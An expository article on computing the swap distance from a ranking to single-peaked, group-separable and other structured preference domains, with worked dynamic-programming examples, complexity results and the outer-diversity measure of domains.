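# Computing the distance from a ranking to the nearest member of a structured preference domain, and estimating the average distance by sampling

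## Rankings, swap distance and restricted domains

Social choice theory studies how groups turn their members' preferences into a common decision. In its standard model, each voter ranks all the candidates from best to worst, and a preference domain is the set of rankings that voters may cast. The general domain contains every possible ranking, while a restricted domain leaves some out, usually because they would look odd in the given setting. For example, where everyone agrees which parties are on the left and which are on the right, hardly anyone ranks the far-left party first and the far-right party second.

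Economists began studying restricted domains because majority preferences can form a cycle when voters may hold any ranking. If three voters hold the rankings a b c, b c a and c a b, then a majority prefers a to b, a majority prefers b to c, and a majority prefers c to a. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. A domain is called a Condorcet domain if no cycle occurs whenever an odd number of voters all hold rankings from it. Computer scientists later took up restricted domains because several voting problems that are intractable in general become easy when preferences have enough structure. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) surveys the research in both fields.

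Each ranking that a restriction excludes lies some distance from the nearest admissible one. In *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains*, Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2026) used this distance to define a measure of domains and worked out how to compute it.

### The distance between two rankings

A ranking, or vote, orders all m candidates without ties. There are m! possible rankings, which is 24 for four candidates, 40,320 for eight, and about 2.4 × 10^18 for twenty. For example, if a voter choosing among four candidates, c1 to c4, likes c1 best, then c4, then c2, and c3 least, their ranking, written from best to worst, is v = c1 c4 c2 c3.

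The swap distance between two rankings, also known as the Kendall tau distance, is the number of candidate pairs that they order differently. Between v and c1 c2 c3 c4 it is 2, because the two rankings disagree only on the order of c2 and c4 and of c3 and c4. The swap distance is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring candidates that turns one ranking into the other. Each swap changes the order of exactly one pair, so there must be at least as many swaps as disagreements. That many swaps are enough, because whenever two rankings differ, some two neighbours in one are in the opposite order in the other, and swapping them removes a disagreement. For example, swapping c4 with c2 and then with c3 turns v into c1 c2 c4 c3 and then c1 c2 c3 c4. The largest possible distance is m(m-1)/2, the number of all pairs, which is the distance between a ranking and its reverse.

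There are other distances between rankings, such as Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many positions each candidate moves. Swap distance is the standard choice in this field, and Faliszewski and colleagues got qualitatively similar results in initial experiments with the footrule.

The distance from a ranking v to a domain D, written swap(D, v), is the smallest swap distance from v to any member of D. It is zero exactly when v belongs to D.

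### Four families of domains

The best-known restriction uses an axis, a fixed left-to-right order of the candidates. A ranking is single-peaked on the axis if, for every t, its top t candidates form an interval of the axis. The voter may have any favourite, but each later candidate must be next to the interval formed by those already ranked. On the axis c1, c2, c3, c4, the ranking c2 c3 c1 c4 is single-peaked, but v is not, because its top two candidates are at opposite ends. Duncan Black introduced the idea in 1948 with quantities such as tax rates in mind. A politician whose ideal rate is 20% should not prefer 70% to 40%. We can count the single-peaked rankings by filling the places from the bottom up. Each place except the top one must go to a candidate at one of the two ends of the remaining axis, so there are two choices for each of m-1 places and 2^(m-1) rankings in total.

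Group-separable preferences rest on a hierarchy of features instead of a line. Every set of two or more candidates must split into two groups so that each voter ranks all of one group above all of the other, though voters may disagree about which group comes first. *The Complexity of Election Problems with Group-Separable Preferences* (Faliszewski, Karpov and Obraztsova, 2020) illustrates this with drinks. Some people prefer all hot drinks to all cold ones and others the reverse, so nobody ranks juice between coffee and green tea. Among hot drinks, some people put coffee above both kinds of tea and others put it below both. Ken-ichi Inada introduced group-separable preferences in the 1960s while looking for conditions that keep majority rule consistent. *A Note on the Simple Majority Decision Rule* (Inada, 1964) presented his conditions as generalisations or modifications of two given by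 Kenneth Arrow. *The Simple Majority Decision Rule* (Inada, 1969) treated a restriction as a list of possible orderings from which each individual chooses freely, which is the sense of "domain" used here.

Such a hierarchy is a tree with the candidates at its leaves. Inada discussed trees of this kind earlier, and *On the Number of Group-Separable Preference Profiles* (Karpov, 2019) gave the definition now in use, in the equivalent form of nested brackets. The domain of a tree consists of all rankings obtained by reversing the order of the children at any set of nodes and then reading the leaves from left to right. A binary tree with m leaves has m-1 branching nodes, each with two possible orders, so the domain again has 2^(m-1) members. The domain is smaller if some node has more than two children. The two most important binary shapes are the caterpillar tree, the tallest kind, in which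 every branching node has at least one leaf as a child, and the balanced tree, which is as flat as possible. If c1 hangs from the root of a caterpillar, c2 from the next node, and c3 and c4 from the last, then c1 must come first or last, and c2 must come at one end of the remaining three. The ranking v breaks the rule for c2, which stands between c4 and c3.

Single-crossing domains put the voters in a line, not the candidates. A set of rankings is single-crossing if someone can list it so that each pair of candidates changes order at most once along the list. James Mirrlees (1971) and Kevin Roberts (1977) arrived at the condition in models of income taxation: sort voters by income, and if one of them prefers a higher tax rate to a lower one, everyone poorer should agree. Here is an example with four candidates:

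c1 c2 c3 c4, c2 c1 c3 c4, c2 c3 c1 c4, c2 c3 c4 c1, c3 c2 c4 c1, c3 c4 c2 c1, c4 c3 c2 c1.

Candidate c1 first moves down to the bottom one place at a time, then c2 moves down to just above c1, and finally c3 and c4 swap places. Each step along such a list reverses at least one pair of candidates that has not been reversed before, and m candidates form only m(m-1)/2 pairs. A single-crossing domain therefore has at most 1 + m(m-1)/2 members, which is 7 for four candidates, and the largest such domains reach this bound.

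In a Euclidean domain, candidates are fixed points in space, and a voter at any point ranks them by distance, nearest first. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed this model for the line in 1950. If c1, c2, c3 and c4 are at positions 0, 2, 3 and 7, a voter at 3 ranks them c3 c2 c1 c4. As the voter moves from left to right, the ranking changes only at the midpoint between two candidates, and the six midpoints here divide the line into seven intervals with one ranking each. One-dimensional Euclidean domains are therefore single-crossing, and they are also single-peaked on the order of the points. In d dimensions, the boundary between two candidates is a flat surface halfway between them, and the number of regions formed by the m(m-1)/2 surfaces grows like m^(2d). More dimensions allow more rankings, and in m-1 dimensions a suitable placement of the candidates allows all of them. The guarantee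 against majority cycles already fails in the plane, where the rankings a b c, b c a and c a b can occur together.

For eight candidates, Faliszewski and colleagues give counts that show the families differ greatly in size. In the Euclidean domains, they placed the candidates at random.

| Domain | Number of rankings | With 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| General | m! | 40,320 |
| Single-peaked | 2^(m-1) | 128 |
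| Group-separable, binary tree | 2^(m-1) | 128 |
| Single-crossing, maximal | 1 + m(m-1)/2 | 29 |
| Euclidean, on a line | 1 + m(m-1)/2 | 29 |
| Euclidean, in the plane | about m^4 | 351 |
| Euclidean, in three dimensions | about m^6 | 2,311 |

### The average distance and outer diversity

To describe a whole domain by one number, Faliszewski and colleagues average the distance over all m! rankings and divide by the largest distance that two rankings can have. They call the result the average normalised swap distance:

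ansd(D) = (1/m!) × (sum of swap(D, u) over all rankings u) ÷ (m(m-1)/2)

The average normalized swap distance, ansd(D), is 0 for the general domain, where every ranking is its own nearest member. It is 1/2 for a domain with a single ranking. A random ranking puts any two candidates in either order with equal probability, so on average it disagrees with the fixed ranking on half of the m(m-1)/2 pairs, which is m(m-1)/4 swaps. No domain has a higher value, because adding members never increases the distance to the nearest one. Outer diversity, defined as 1 - 2 ansd(D), rescales this value so that higher means better coverage, with 0 for a single ranking and 1 for the general domain.

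With four candidates, 8 of the 24 rankings are single-peaked on the axis c1, c2, c3, c4, another 8 are one swap away, 6 are two swaps away and 2 are three swaps away. The distances add up to 26, so ansd is 26/(24 × 6), or about 0.18, and outer diversity is about 0.64. The caterpillar domain described above also has 8 members but covers the space of rankings better. Of the other 16 rankings, 12 are one swap from it and 4 are two swaps from it, so the distances add up to 20 and outer diversity is about 0.72.

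That difference matters because a domain may serve as the list of rankings voters can choose from, and someone whose true ranking is missing has to settle for another. Social choice theorists have long searched for large Condorcet domains on the view that more rankings give voters more freedom. Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026) argue in *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* that outer diversity measures this freedom more directly than size does, and their results for eight candidates support this. The largest Condorcet domain has 224 rankings, but only four of the eight candidates ever come first in them, and its outer diversity is 0.435. The single-peaked domain, with 128 rankings, has nearly the same outer diversity, 0.432, while the caterpillar domain, also with 128, reaches 0.613. A random ranking of eight candidates is on average about 8 swaps from the nearest single-peaked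 ranking and 5.4 from the nearest caterpillar one, out of a possible 28. These averages give every ranking equal weight, which no real electorate does, so they describe how well a domain covers the space of rankings, not how much a restriction would affect the voters of a particular country.

The measure also helps in choosing test data. Researchers in computational social choice often run voting rules on artificial elections, and experiments on a domain concentrated in one part of the space may miss behaviour that a more spread-out domain would reveal. For this reason, Faliszewski and colleagues recommend the caterpillar domain for experiments, even where it is not a realistic model of voters. An earlier paper by the same four authors, *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025), compared domains by their inner diversity. Inner diversity measures how hard it is to sort a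 domain's members into a few tight clusters, and is expressed as a list of numbers, one for each number of clusters. The two approaches rank the domains in much the same order, but outer diversity is a single number and easier to interpret.

### Three problems, and the cost of listing

The basic task is to compute swap(D, v) for one ranking v and a known domain D, with its axis or tree given. Finding ansd(D) means averaging that distance over all m! rankings, or estimating the average from a random sample. The problem is different when the input is a whole election, meaning a set of candidates and a list of voters' rankings, and the domain is not given. The task is then to find, for example, the axis that requires the fewest total swaps to make every voter single-peaked.

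The distance from the ranking v to the single-peaked domain depends on whether the axis is fixed. It is 2 for the axis c1, c2, c3, c4, but zero if the axis can be chosen freely, because v is single-peaked on the axis c2, c1, c4, c3. As Elkind and colleagues explain, every ranking of m candidates is single-peaked on 2^(m-1) axes, which can be built by starting with the top candidate and placing each next one to the left or right of those already there. One voter alone can therefore always find a suitable axis, and the problem becomes difficult only when many voters have to share one.

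How hard such problems are depends on how the work grows with m. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size. A running time of O(m^2) means at most a constant times m^2 steps. Adding one candidate doubles 2^(m-1) but barely changes m^2. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right evidence. For the domains above, "is v within d swaps of D?" is in NP, because a close enough member of D serves as the evidence. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. These definitions concern the worst case, so an NP-hard problem may still have many easy inputs.

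The obvious way to find swap(D, v) is to compare v with every member of D. For the single-peaked domain on c1, c2, c3, c4 this takes eight comparisons:

| Single-peaked ranking | Swap distance from v = c1 c4 c2 c3 |
|---|---|
| c1 c2 c3 c4 | 2 |
| c2 c1 c3 c4 | 3 |
| c2 c3 c1 c4 | 4 |
| c2 c3 c4 c1 | 5 |
| c3 c2 c1 c4 | 5 |
| c3 c2 c4 c1 | 6 |
| c3 c4 c2 c1 | 5 |
| c4 c3 c2 c1 | 4 |

The minimum is 2, at c1 c2 c3 c4. Each comparison is fast, since an algorithm that Timothy Chan and Mihai Pătrașcu published in 2010 counts the disagreements between two rankings in time O(m√(log m)). For single-crossing domains, and for Euclidean ones in a few dimensions, the number of comparisons grows only polynomially, so listing every member is feasible. For single-peaked and binary group-separable domains, the number doubles with every added candidate, reaching 524,288 at twenty candidates and about 6 ×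 10^29 at a hundred. At a billion comparisons a second, a hundred candidates would take some 20 trillion years. Faliszewski and colleagues could still estimate the outer diversity of the single-peaked domain for 1,000 candidates, at around 0.039, because the domain's structure lets an algorithm find the nearest member in O(m^2) steps without listing the others.

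## The nearest single-peaked ranking

Trying every way to fill a single-peaked ranking from the bottom up, choosing the left or right end of the remaining axis at each step, lists the whole domain. Always choosing the end that takes fewer swaps to move into place avoids this but can miss the nearest ranking. For v = c1 c5 c4 c3 c2 on the axis c1, c2, c3, c4, c5, moving c1 to the bottom takes four swaps and moving c5 there takes three, so this rule puts c5 last. It then puts c4, c3 and c2 in the next places up and ends at c1 c2 c3 c4 c5, six swaps from v. Moving c1 to the bottom of v instead gives the single-peaked ranking c5 c4 c3 c2 c1, which is only four swaps away.

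Faliszewski and colleagues find the nearest single-peaked ranking by dynamic programming, which splits a task into overlapping subtasks, solves each once and stores the answers for reuse.

### The recurrence

Suppose the lowest l + r places of a single-peaked ranking already hold the l leftmost and the r rightmost candidates of the axis. The unplaced candidates form an interval, and one of its two ends must take the next place up. If candidate x takes that place, all the other unplaced candidates will finish above it. Placing x therefore adds one pairwise disagreement with v for each unplaced candidate that v ranks below x.

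The swaps counted at each step add up to the swap distance between v and the finished ranking, because each pair of candidates is counted exactly once, when the lower of the two is placed. The number of swaps at a step depends only on which candidates are still waiting, not on the order in which the others were placed. The algorithm therefore needs to remember only the ordering with the fewest swaps among all the ways to put the same l + r candidates at the bottom, and A(l, r) is that number of swaps.

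Two tables hold the costs of single steps. Among the candidates in positions i to j on the axis, L(i, j) is the number that v ranks below the leftmost one, and R(i, j) is the number that v ranks below the rightmost one. Starting from A(0, 0) = 0, the algorithm computes

A(l, r) = min{ A(l-1, r) + L(l, m-r), A(l, r-1) + R(l+1, m-r+1) }

The first expression is the distance if the most recently added candidate came from the left end, and the second is the distance if it came from the right. When l or r is zero, only one expression applies.

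To prove the recurrence, Faliszewski and colleagues define A(l, r) as the distance from v to the nearest ranking whose lowest l + r places follow the single-peaked rule and whose other places are free. The candidates in the free places can keep their order from v. They all stay above the candidates in the lowest l + r places, so rearranging them affects only pairs within that group, and v's order produces no disagreements on those pairs.

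Let u be a nearest ranking of this kind in which the left candidate x was placed last. Moving x up to its place in v's order among the waiting candidates gives a ranking u' of the kind that A(l-1, r) describes. This u' is also a nearest one, because any better arrangement of the l + r - 1 candidates below x in u would improve u too. Compared with u', u has extra disagreements with v only on the pairs of x with waiting candidates that v ranks below x, and L(l, m-r) counts these pairs. The distance from v to u is therefore A(l-1, r) + L(l, m-r). The same argument gives a total for the right end, and A(l, r) is the smaller of the two totals.

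When a single candidate is left, it takes the top place and adds nothing to the distance. Each entry with l + r = m-1 is therefore the distance from v to the nearest single-peaked ranking with a particular favourite, and the smallest of these m entries is the distance from v to the domain.

### Four candidates, step by step

For v = c1 c4 c2 c3 on the axis c1, c2, c3, c4, the table fills up as follows. Each option is an earlier entry plus the distance added by the latest step.

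| Entry | Still waiting | Left end went in last | Right end went in last | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A(1,0) | c2, c3, c4 | c1: 0 + 3 | – | 3 |
| A(0,1) | c1, c2, c3 | – | c4: 0 + 2 | 2 |
| A(2,0) | c3, c4 | c2: 3 + 1 | – | 4 |
| A(1,1) | c2, c3 | c1: 2 + 2 | c4: 3 + 2 | 4 |
| A(0,2) | c1, c2 | – | c3: 2 + 0 | 2 |
| A(3,0) | c4 | c3: 4 + 0 | – | 4 |
| A(2,1) | c3 | c2: 4 + 1 | c4: 4 + 1 | 5 |
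| A(1,2) | c2 | c1: 2 + 1 | c3: 4 + 0 | 3 |
| A(0,3) | c1 | – | c2: 2 + 0 | 2 |

The entry A(1,1) shows how the algorithm saves computation. Candidates c1 and c4 can occupy the two lowest places in either order. Putting c4 at the bottom and c1 above it adds 4 to the distance, and the reverse adds 5. Any given placement of c2 and c3 then adds the same amount in both cases, so the algorithm discards the second order.

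The last four rows give the distances with each candidate on top: 2 for c1, 3 for c2, 5 for c3 and 4 for c4. The distance from v to the domain is the smallest of these, 2. To recover the nearest ranking, the algorithm works backwards from A(0,3), following the option that gave the minimum at each step. Candidate c4 was added first, at the bottom, then c3 and c2 above it, leaving c1 for the top. The nearest ranking is therefore c1 c2 c3 c4. Where two options tie, there is more than one best ranking with the same top candidate. The tie at A(2,1) gives c3 c2 c1 c4 and c3 c4 c2 c1, both five swaps from v.

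### The running time

There are m(m+1)/2 entries A(l, r), and computing each one takes one comparison of two sums. With four candidates there are 10 entries, slightly more than the 8 rankings in the domain, but with a hundred candidates there are only 5,050.

Faliszewski and colleagues build the tables L and R beforehand, one candidate at a time, so that they don't have to recount, for each entry, how many waiting candidates v ranks below x. Extending the interval by one candidate on the right raises L by one if v ranks the leftmost candidate above the new one, and otherwise leaves L unchanged. Extending it on the left updates R in the same way. Each entry then takes a constant number of steps, so the whole computation takes O(m^2). Recounting would take up to m steps for each entry, and O(m^3) in total.

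The 2014 journal version of *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2011) gives an earlier dynamic program for the same problem, which takes O(m^3) time. The paper studies whether elections that are easy to manipulate when every voter is single-peaked stay easy to manipulate when voters are only nearly so. Under one of its definitions of "nearly", every voter's ranking is within k swaps of a ranking that is single-peaked on a known axis.

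Their results on the veto rule, under which the candidate with the fewest last places wins, show how such a bound can help. Suppose there are at least five candidates and every voter is within one swap of the domain. Then some candidate x has at least two others on each side of it on the axis, and no voter can rank x last. If a voter did, one swap could only move x up to second from the bottom, and a single-peaked ranking needs an end of the remaining axis there. Since x has no last places, it is always among the winners, so a group of manipulators can make another candidate win only if nobody outside the group ranks that candidate last, which is quick to check. With three or four candidates there need not be any such x, and the manipulation problem with weighted voters is NP-complete.

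The same authors also considered swaps on the axis instead of in the ranking, to model voters who see the axis slightly differently from everyone else. The two counts can differ. For example, the ranking c4 c1 c2 c3 is three swaps from the nearest ranking that is single-peaked on the axis c1, c2, c3, c4, but two swaps turn the axis into c2, c1, c4, c3, on which the ranking is single-peaked. Both versions take the axis as input. When the axis is unknown, deciding whether a whole election is nearly single-peaked is NP-complete for many measures of nearness, according to *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*.

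### Candidates on a circle

Some options have a natural order but no ends, such as the hours of the day when people in different time zones schedule an online meeting. Dominik Peters and Martin Lackner introduced the corresponding domain in 2020. A ranking is single-peaked on a circle if its top t candidates form an unbroken arc for every t. The favourite can be any of the m candidates, and each later place offers two choices until only one candidate is left, so the domain has m × 2^(m-2) rankings. With eight candidates that is 512, four times as many as on an axis, and a random ranking is on average about 5.5 swaps from the nearest one, compared with 8 on an axis. The larger domain also allows majority cycles, as Elkind and colleagues note. With three candidates, it contains every ranking.

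Cutting the circle between two neighbours turns it into an axis, and there are m places to cut. Any ranking that is single-peaked on the circle is also single-peaked on the axis made by cutting next to its last-place candidate. The arcs formed by its top candidates exclude that candidate until all m are included, so the cut does not split them. Conversely, every interval of a cut axis is an arc of the circle, so any ranking that is single-peaked on the axis is also single-peaked on the circle. The distance to the circle domain is therefore the smallest of the distances to the m single-peaked domains, and running the O(m^2) program once for each cut takes O(m^3) time.

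Much of that work is repetition. An arc of t candidates survives m-t+1 of the m cuts, so the separate runs keep solving the same subtasks. Faliszewski and colleagues remove the repetition with a program that works on arcs directly and fills the ranking from the top down:

- Start with each candidate in turn as the favourite. The cost is the number of candidates that v ranks above it.
- Extend an arc by the neighbour y at either end. The added cost is the number of candidates outside the new arc that v ranks above y, since all of them will finish below y.
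- Keep the cheaper way of reaching each arc, and stop at arcs of m-1 candidates, because the last candidate has only one place to go.

There are only m(m-1) such arcs, and the number of swaps each step adds can be looked up in constant time from tables like L and R, so the total time is O(m^2). For v = c1 c4 c2 c3 on the circle c1, c2, c3, c4, the program can start with c1, then extend to its neighbour c4 and then to c2 without adding any swaps. The distance is therefore zero, although v is two swaps from the single-peaked domain on the axis. Of the 24 rankings of four candidates, 16 are single-peaked on this circle and each of the other 8 is one swap away.

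### Candidates on a tree

Single-peakedness can also be defined on a tree instead of an axis. Suppose the candidates are possible sites for a library, spread along roads that fork but never form a loop, and each voter prefers nearer sites. A voter's t nearest sites are always connected, because any site on the way to one of them is nearer still. Gabrielle Demange defined the general condition in 1982. A ranking is single-peaked on a tree if, for every t, its top t candidates form a connected part of the tree. Every node of this tree is a candidate, whereas in the trees used for group-separable preferences only the leaves are candidates. A leaf here is a candidate with one neighbour, and an axis is a tree with two leaves. If an odd number of voters have such preferences, there is always a Condorcet winner, a candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others, though the majority preferences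 among the other candidates may contain cycles.

The dynamic program carries over almost unchanged. Removing an end of an interval becomes removing a leaf from whatever part of the tree remains. If S is the connected set of candidates still waiting, then

A(S) = min over all y next to S of { A(S ∪ {y}) + number of candidates in S that v ranks below y }

where y is the latest candidate to go in. The computation starts from the full set, at cost zero, and works down to sets of one candidate. The smallest value among those is the distance. The proof is the same as before, since the waiting candidates can again keep v's order.

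The number of subtasks changes on a tree. On an axis, a connected set can be described by how many candidates are missing on the left and how many on the right. On a tree with k leaves, the description needs k numbers, which are the distances from each leaf to the nearest member of the set. These distances identify the set, because if a connected set S contains a candidate c that another connected set S' lacks, then the path from some leaf to S' passes through c, and that leaf is closer to S than to S'. Each distance can take at most m values, so there are at most m^k sets. Each set has at most k neighbouring candidates to try, because the branch behind each of them contains at least one leaf. Faliszewski and colleagues obtain a running time of O(k m^k).

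This is polynomial for any fixed k. One of the domains studied uses an axis with a fork at each end, which has four leaves, so computing the distance takes O(m^4) time. But the exponent grows with k, and not just because the bound is loose. If 21 candidates are arranged as a centre with k legs of equal length, a connected set that includes the centre can keep any number of candidates from each leg, counting outwards, independently of the other legs.

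| Number of legs | Candidates per leg | Connected sets that include the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 121 |
| 4 | 5 | 1,296 |
| 5 | 4 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 2 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

The last row is a star, in which every candidate except the centre is a leaf joined only to the centre. It takes the program the most work, although the distance can be found without the program. If a leaf comes first in a ranking, the centre must come second, because the leaf has no other neighbour. Whether the centre is first or second, the candidates after it are all its neighbours, so they can come in any order. The domain therefore consists of all rankings with the centre first or second.

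One swap moves the centre by at most one place, and moving it up to second place is enough. If the centre has position p in v, the distance is

max(p - 2, 0)

With c3 as the centre, the ranking v = c1 c4 c2 c3 is two swaps away from the domain, and the nearest ranking is c1 c3 c4 c2. With c2 as the centre, the distance is 1, and with c1 or c4 it is 0. The formula also makes it easy to calculate the exact average distance over all rankings.

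### Trees with many leaves

The star shows that the problem can be easy even on a tree with many leaves. Faliszewski and colleagues give no polynomial algorithm for trees with an unlimited number of leaves, and their later paper on Condorcet domains describes the tree program as non-polynomial. They prove that the problem is NP-hard for arbitrary graphs, but their proof uses graphs with cycles, so it does not cover trees. An answer for trees follows from older work on partial orders.

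A partial order fixes the order of some pairs of candidates and leaves other pairs open. A linear extension is a full ranking that respects all the fixed pairs. If the tree is rooted at a candidate r, every other candidate has exactly one parent. A ranking with r on top is single-peaked on the tree exactly when each candidate comes after its parent. If a candidate came before its parent, the candidates from r down to it in the ranking would be disconnected, because the parent lies on the path between it and r. If every candidate comes after its parent, each one connects to r through candidates ranked above it. The single-peaked rankings with r on top are therefore the linear extensions of a partial order, and the distance to the whole domain is the smallest of the m distances to these sets, one for each choice of r.

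In *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances*, Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier (2011) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ranking is within a given number of swaps of some linear extension of a partial order. Their proof uses a very simple partial order, made of separate chains of twelve candidates each, in which the order is fixed within each chain and unrestricted between chains.

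The reduction starts from a problem in graph drawing. Each of n stars has four arms whose outer ends have fixed places on an upper line, and the task is to order the stars' centres on a lower line so that the arms cross as little as possible. Each star becomes a chain of four candidates, and the ranking v lists these candidates in the order of the arm ends. As long as the four members of every chain stay together in the linear extension, each crossing corresponds to one disagreement with v. To keep chains from interleaving, the reduction adds eight more candidates to each chain, four before and four after the original ones, and places them in v so that mixing two chains always adds at least as many disagreements as it removes. When the chains stay separate, the added candidates account for exactly 32n^2 + 24n disagreements. So a drawing with at most k crossings exists if and only if v is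 within 32n^2 + 24n + k swaps of a linear extension.

A short argument carries the hardness over to trees. Join the first candidate of every chain to a new centre r, and attach to r a set of extra leaves, more of them than there are pairs of chain candidates. Extend v by putting r first and the extra leaves next, followed by the chain candidates in their old order. Now consider where the nearest single-peaked ranking can start:

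- If it started with a chain candidate x, then r and all the extra leaves would come below x. That alone would produce more disagreements than any ordering of the chains could.
- If it started with an extra leaf, r would have to come second, and swapping the two would bring the ranking closer to v.

It must therefore start with r. Since r and the extra leaves can stay where they are without adding to the distance, its distance equals the distance from the original v to the nearest linear extension of the chains. A polynomial-time algorithm that works for every tree would solve an NP-complete problem, so none exists unless P = NP.

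The line between easy and hard trees is only partly known. In *Ranking chain sum orders*, Brandenburg and Gleißner (2016) showed that the problem for separate chains is polynomial if the number of chains is bounded, or if no chain has more than two candidates. The bounded case matches the O(k m^k) program. The short-chain case extends the result for stars to trees whose legs have one or two candidates. At most two candidates can come before the centre in such a tree, so an algorithm can try every beginning and treat the rest as separate chains. The problem is NP-complete for chains of twelve or more candidates, and neither result covers lengths from three to eleven. Brandenburg and Gleißner also proved hardness for the partial order that results from a knockout tournament, which is a tree with the champion at the top because every other player loses exactly one match.

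Hardness rules out a fast exact method for all trees, but Brandenburg and colleagues gave a polynomial algorithm that finds a linear extension at most twice as far from v as the nearest one. It begins with a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. For each pair of candidates a and b, the program has a variable between 0 and 1 for the degree to which a comes before b. The variable is 1 where the partial order places a before b, and further constraints limit cycles among any three candidates. Because fractions are allowed, the program is easy to solve and its optimum is never larger than the true minimum.

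The algorithm then rounds every number to 0 or 1. Some cycles may remain, so it picks one candidate as a pivot, sorts the others to its left or right, and repeats this on both sides. Some choice of pivot always keeps the cost within twice that of the linear program. For a tree domain, running the algorithm once for each possible top candidate and keeping the best result gives the same guarantee.

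Other exact methods are fast when some quantity besides the number of candidates is small. *Diversity in Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2021) gives a dynamic program for finding a minimum-weight linear extension of a partial order. It uses a path decomposition, which covers a graph with a sequence of overlapping sets, and is fast when these sets are small. Brandenburg and Gleißner found that, for separate chains and for knockout tournaments, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the distance, meaning that the running time is polynomial in the number of candidates, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the distance.

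Such a method suits rankings that are already close to the domain, which random rankings usually are not. In a tree whose legs have twelve candidates each, a ranking that starts at the centre must order all 66 pairs in each leg outwards. A random ranking disagrees with that order on an average of 33 pairs per leg. A ranking that starts elsewhere can relax the requirement in only one leg, so the typical distance grows at least in proportion to the number of legs.

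## The nearest group-separable ranking

Group-separable domains also come from trees, but their candidates are only at the leaves, so the nearest ranking is easy to find on every tree. A binary tree with a hundred leaves has 99 branching nodes and defines 2^99 rankings, but an algorithm can find the nearest one with 99 comparisons of two numbers. This works because the order of the children at one node does not affect how much any other node adds to the distance.

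### One node for each pair

The lowest common ancestor of two candidates a and b is the node where the branches up from their leaves first meet. Since a and b lie under different children of this node, the order of its children determines which of them comes first. No other node affects their relative order, because reversing a node further down moves a or b only within its own group, and reversing one further up moves both together.

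Each pair of candidates therefore belongs to exactly one node. The swap distance between v and any ranking in the domain is the sum, over all nodes, of the pairs at that node that the two rankings order differently. Suppose a node's children hold the groups of candidates C1, C2, ..., Ck from left to right. Its two possible costs are

keep = sum over all i < j of the number of pairs (a in Ci, b in Cj) where v ranks b above a

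reverse = sum over all i < j of the number of pairs (a in Ci, b in Cj) where v ranks a above b

and the distance to the domain is

swap(D, v) = sum over all nodes of min{ keep, reverse }

Faliszewski and colleagues compute both sums at every node and choose the order with the lower one. This gives a ranking in the domain that is nearest to v, because the distance from v to any ranking in the domain is the total of one of the two sums from each node. The algorithm looks at each of the m(m-1)/2 pairs once, at the node the pair belongs to, so it takes O(m^2) time.

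On a group-separable tree, the algorithm can always choose the option that adds less distance and still find the nearest ranking, so it needs no table of partial solutions. The same approach can fail on an axis, where each placement changes how much distance later placements add.

### Four candidates on two trees

The table shows the calculation for v = c1 c4 c2 c3 on the caterpillar that splits off c1 and then c2, and on the balanced tree that pairs c1 with c2 and c3 with c4.

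| Tree | Groups at the node | First group on top | Second group on top | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar | c1 and {c2, c3, c4} | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Caterpillar | c2 and {c3, c4} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Caterpillar | c3 and c4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced | {c1, c2} and {c3, c4} | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Balanced | c1 and c2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Balanced | c3 and c4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking v is one swap from both the caterpillar and balanced group-separable domains, and two from the single-peaked domain. On the caterpillar tree, c2 is between c4 and c3 in v, and moving it to either side takes one swap, so the two nearest rankings are c1 c2 c4 c3 and c1 c4 c3 c2. In a binary tree, every node with such a tie doubles the number of nearest rankings. The balanced tree has no tie for v, because the only disagreement at its root is that v ranks c4 above c2. Its nearest ranking is c1 c2 c4 c3.

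The same node costs can be used to count the rankings that are one swap away from a domain, which are those where one node has cost 1 and all the others have cost 0. In a balanced tree with eight leaves, the node with cost 1 can be the root or either of the two nodes below it. Each of these three nodes accounts for 128 rankings, as many as the domain itself has, for a total of 384. In the caterpillar with eight leaves, five nodes account for 128 rankings each. The node with three leaves below it accounts for only 64, because a ranking with a tie there is one swap away from two members of the domain. The total is 704, or 5.5 per member of the domain, compared with 3 per member for the balanced tree. Faliszewski and colleagues report the totals of 384 and 704 and take them as a sign of how widely a domain's members are spread.

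### Counting faster

Faliszewski and colleagues find the distance for caterpillars and balanced trees in O(m log m) time, where m is the number of candidates, without examining every pair. With 1,000 candidates, there are 499,500 pairs, while m log2 m is about 10,000.

Each branching node of a caterpillar separates one candidate c from the t candidates further down the tree. If v ranks s of those candidates above c, then putting c first reverses the order of s pairs in v, and putting c last reverses t - s. The algorithm therefore only has to compute s at each node. It works up from the deepest node, storing the positions in v of the candidates it has already handled in a balanced search tree, which keeps them in sorted order and has a depth of O(log m).

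Every entry of the search tree also stores the number of entries in the branch below it. To find s, the algorithm walks down the tree to where c's position belongs. Whenever it turns towards larger numbers, it counts the entry it is leaving and all the smaller numbers in the branch below that entry, without visiting them. Finding s and inserting c's position each take O(log m) steps.

In v = c1 c4 c2 c3, candidate c4 has position 2, c3 has position 4, c2 has position 3 and c1 has position 1. The algorithm stores 2 for c4 and then handles the others:

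- For c3, one of the one stored positions is smaller, so the cost is min{1, 0} = 0.
- For c2, one of the two stored positions is smaller, so the cost is min{1, 1} = 1.
- For c1, none of the three stored positions is smaller, so the cost is min{0, 3} = 0.

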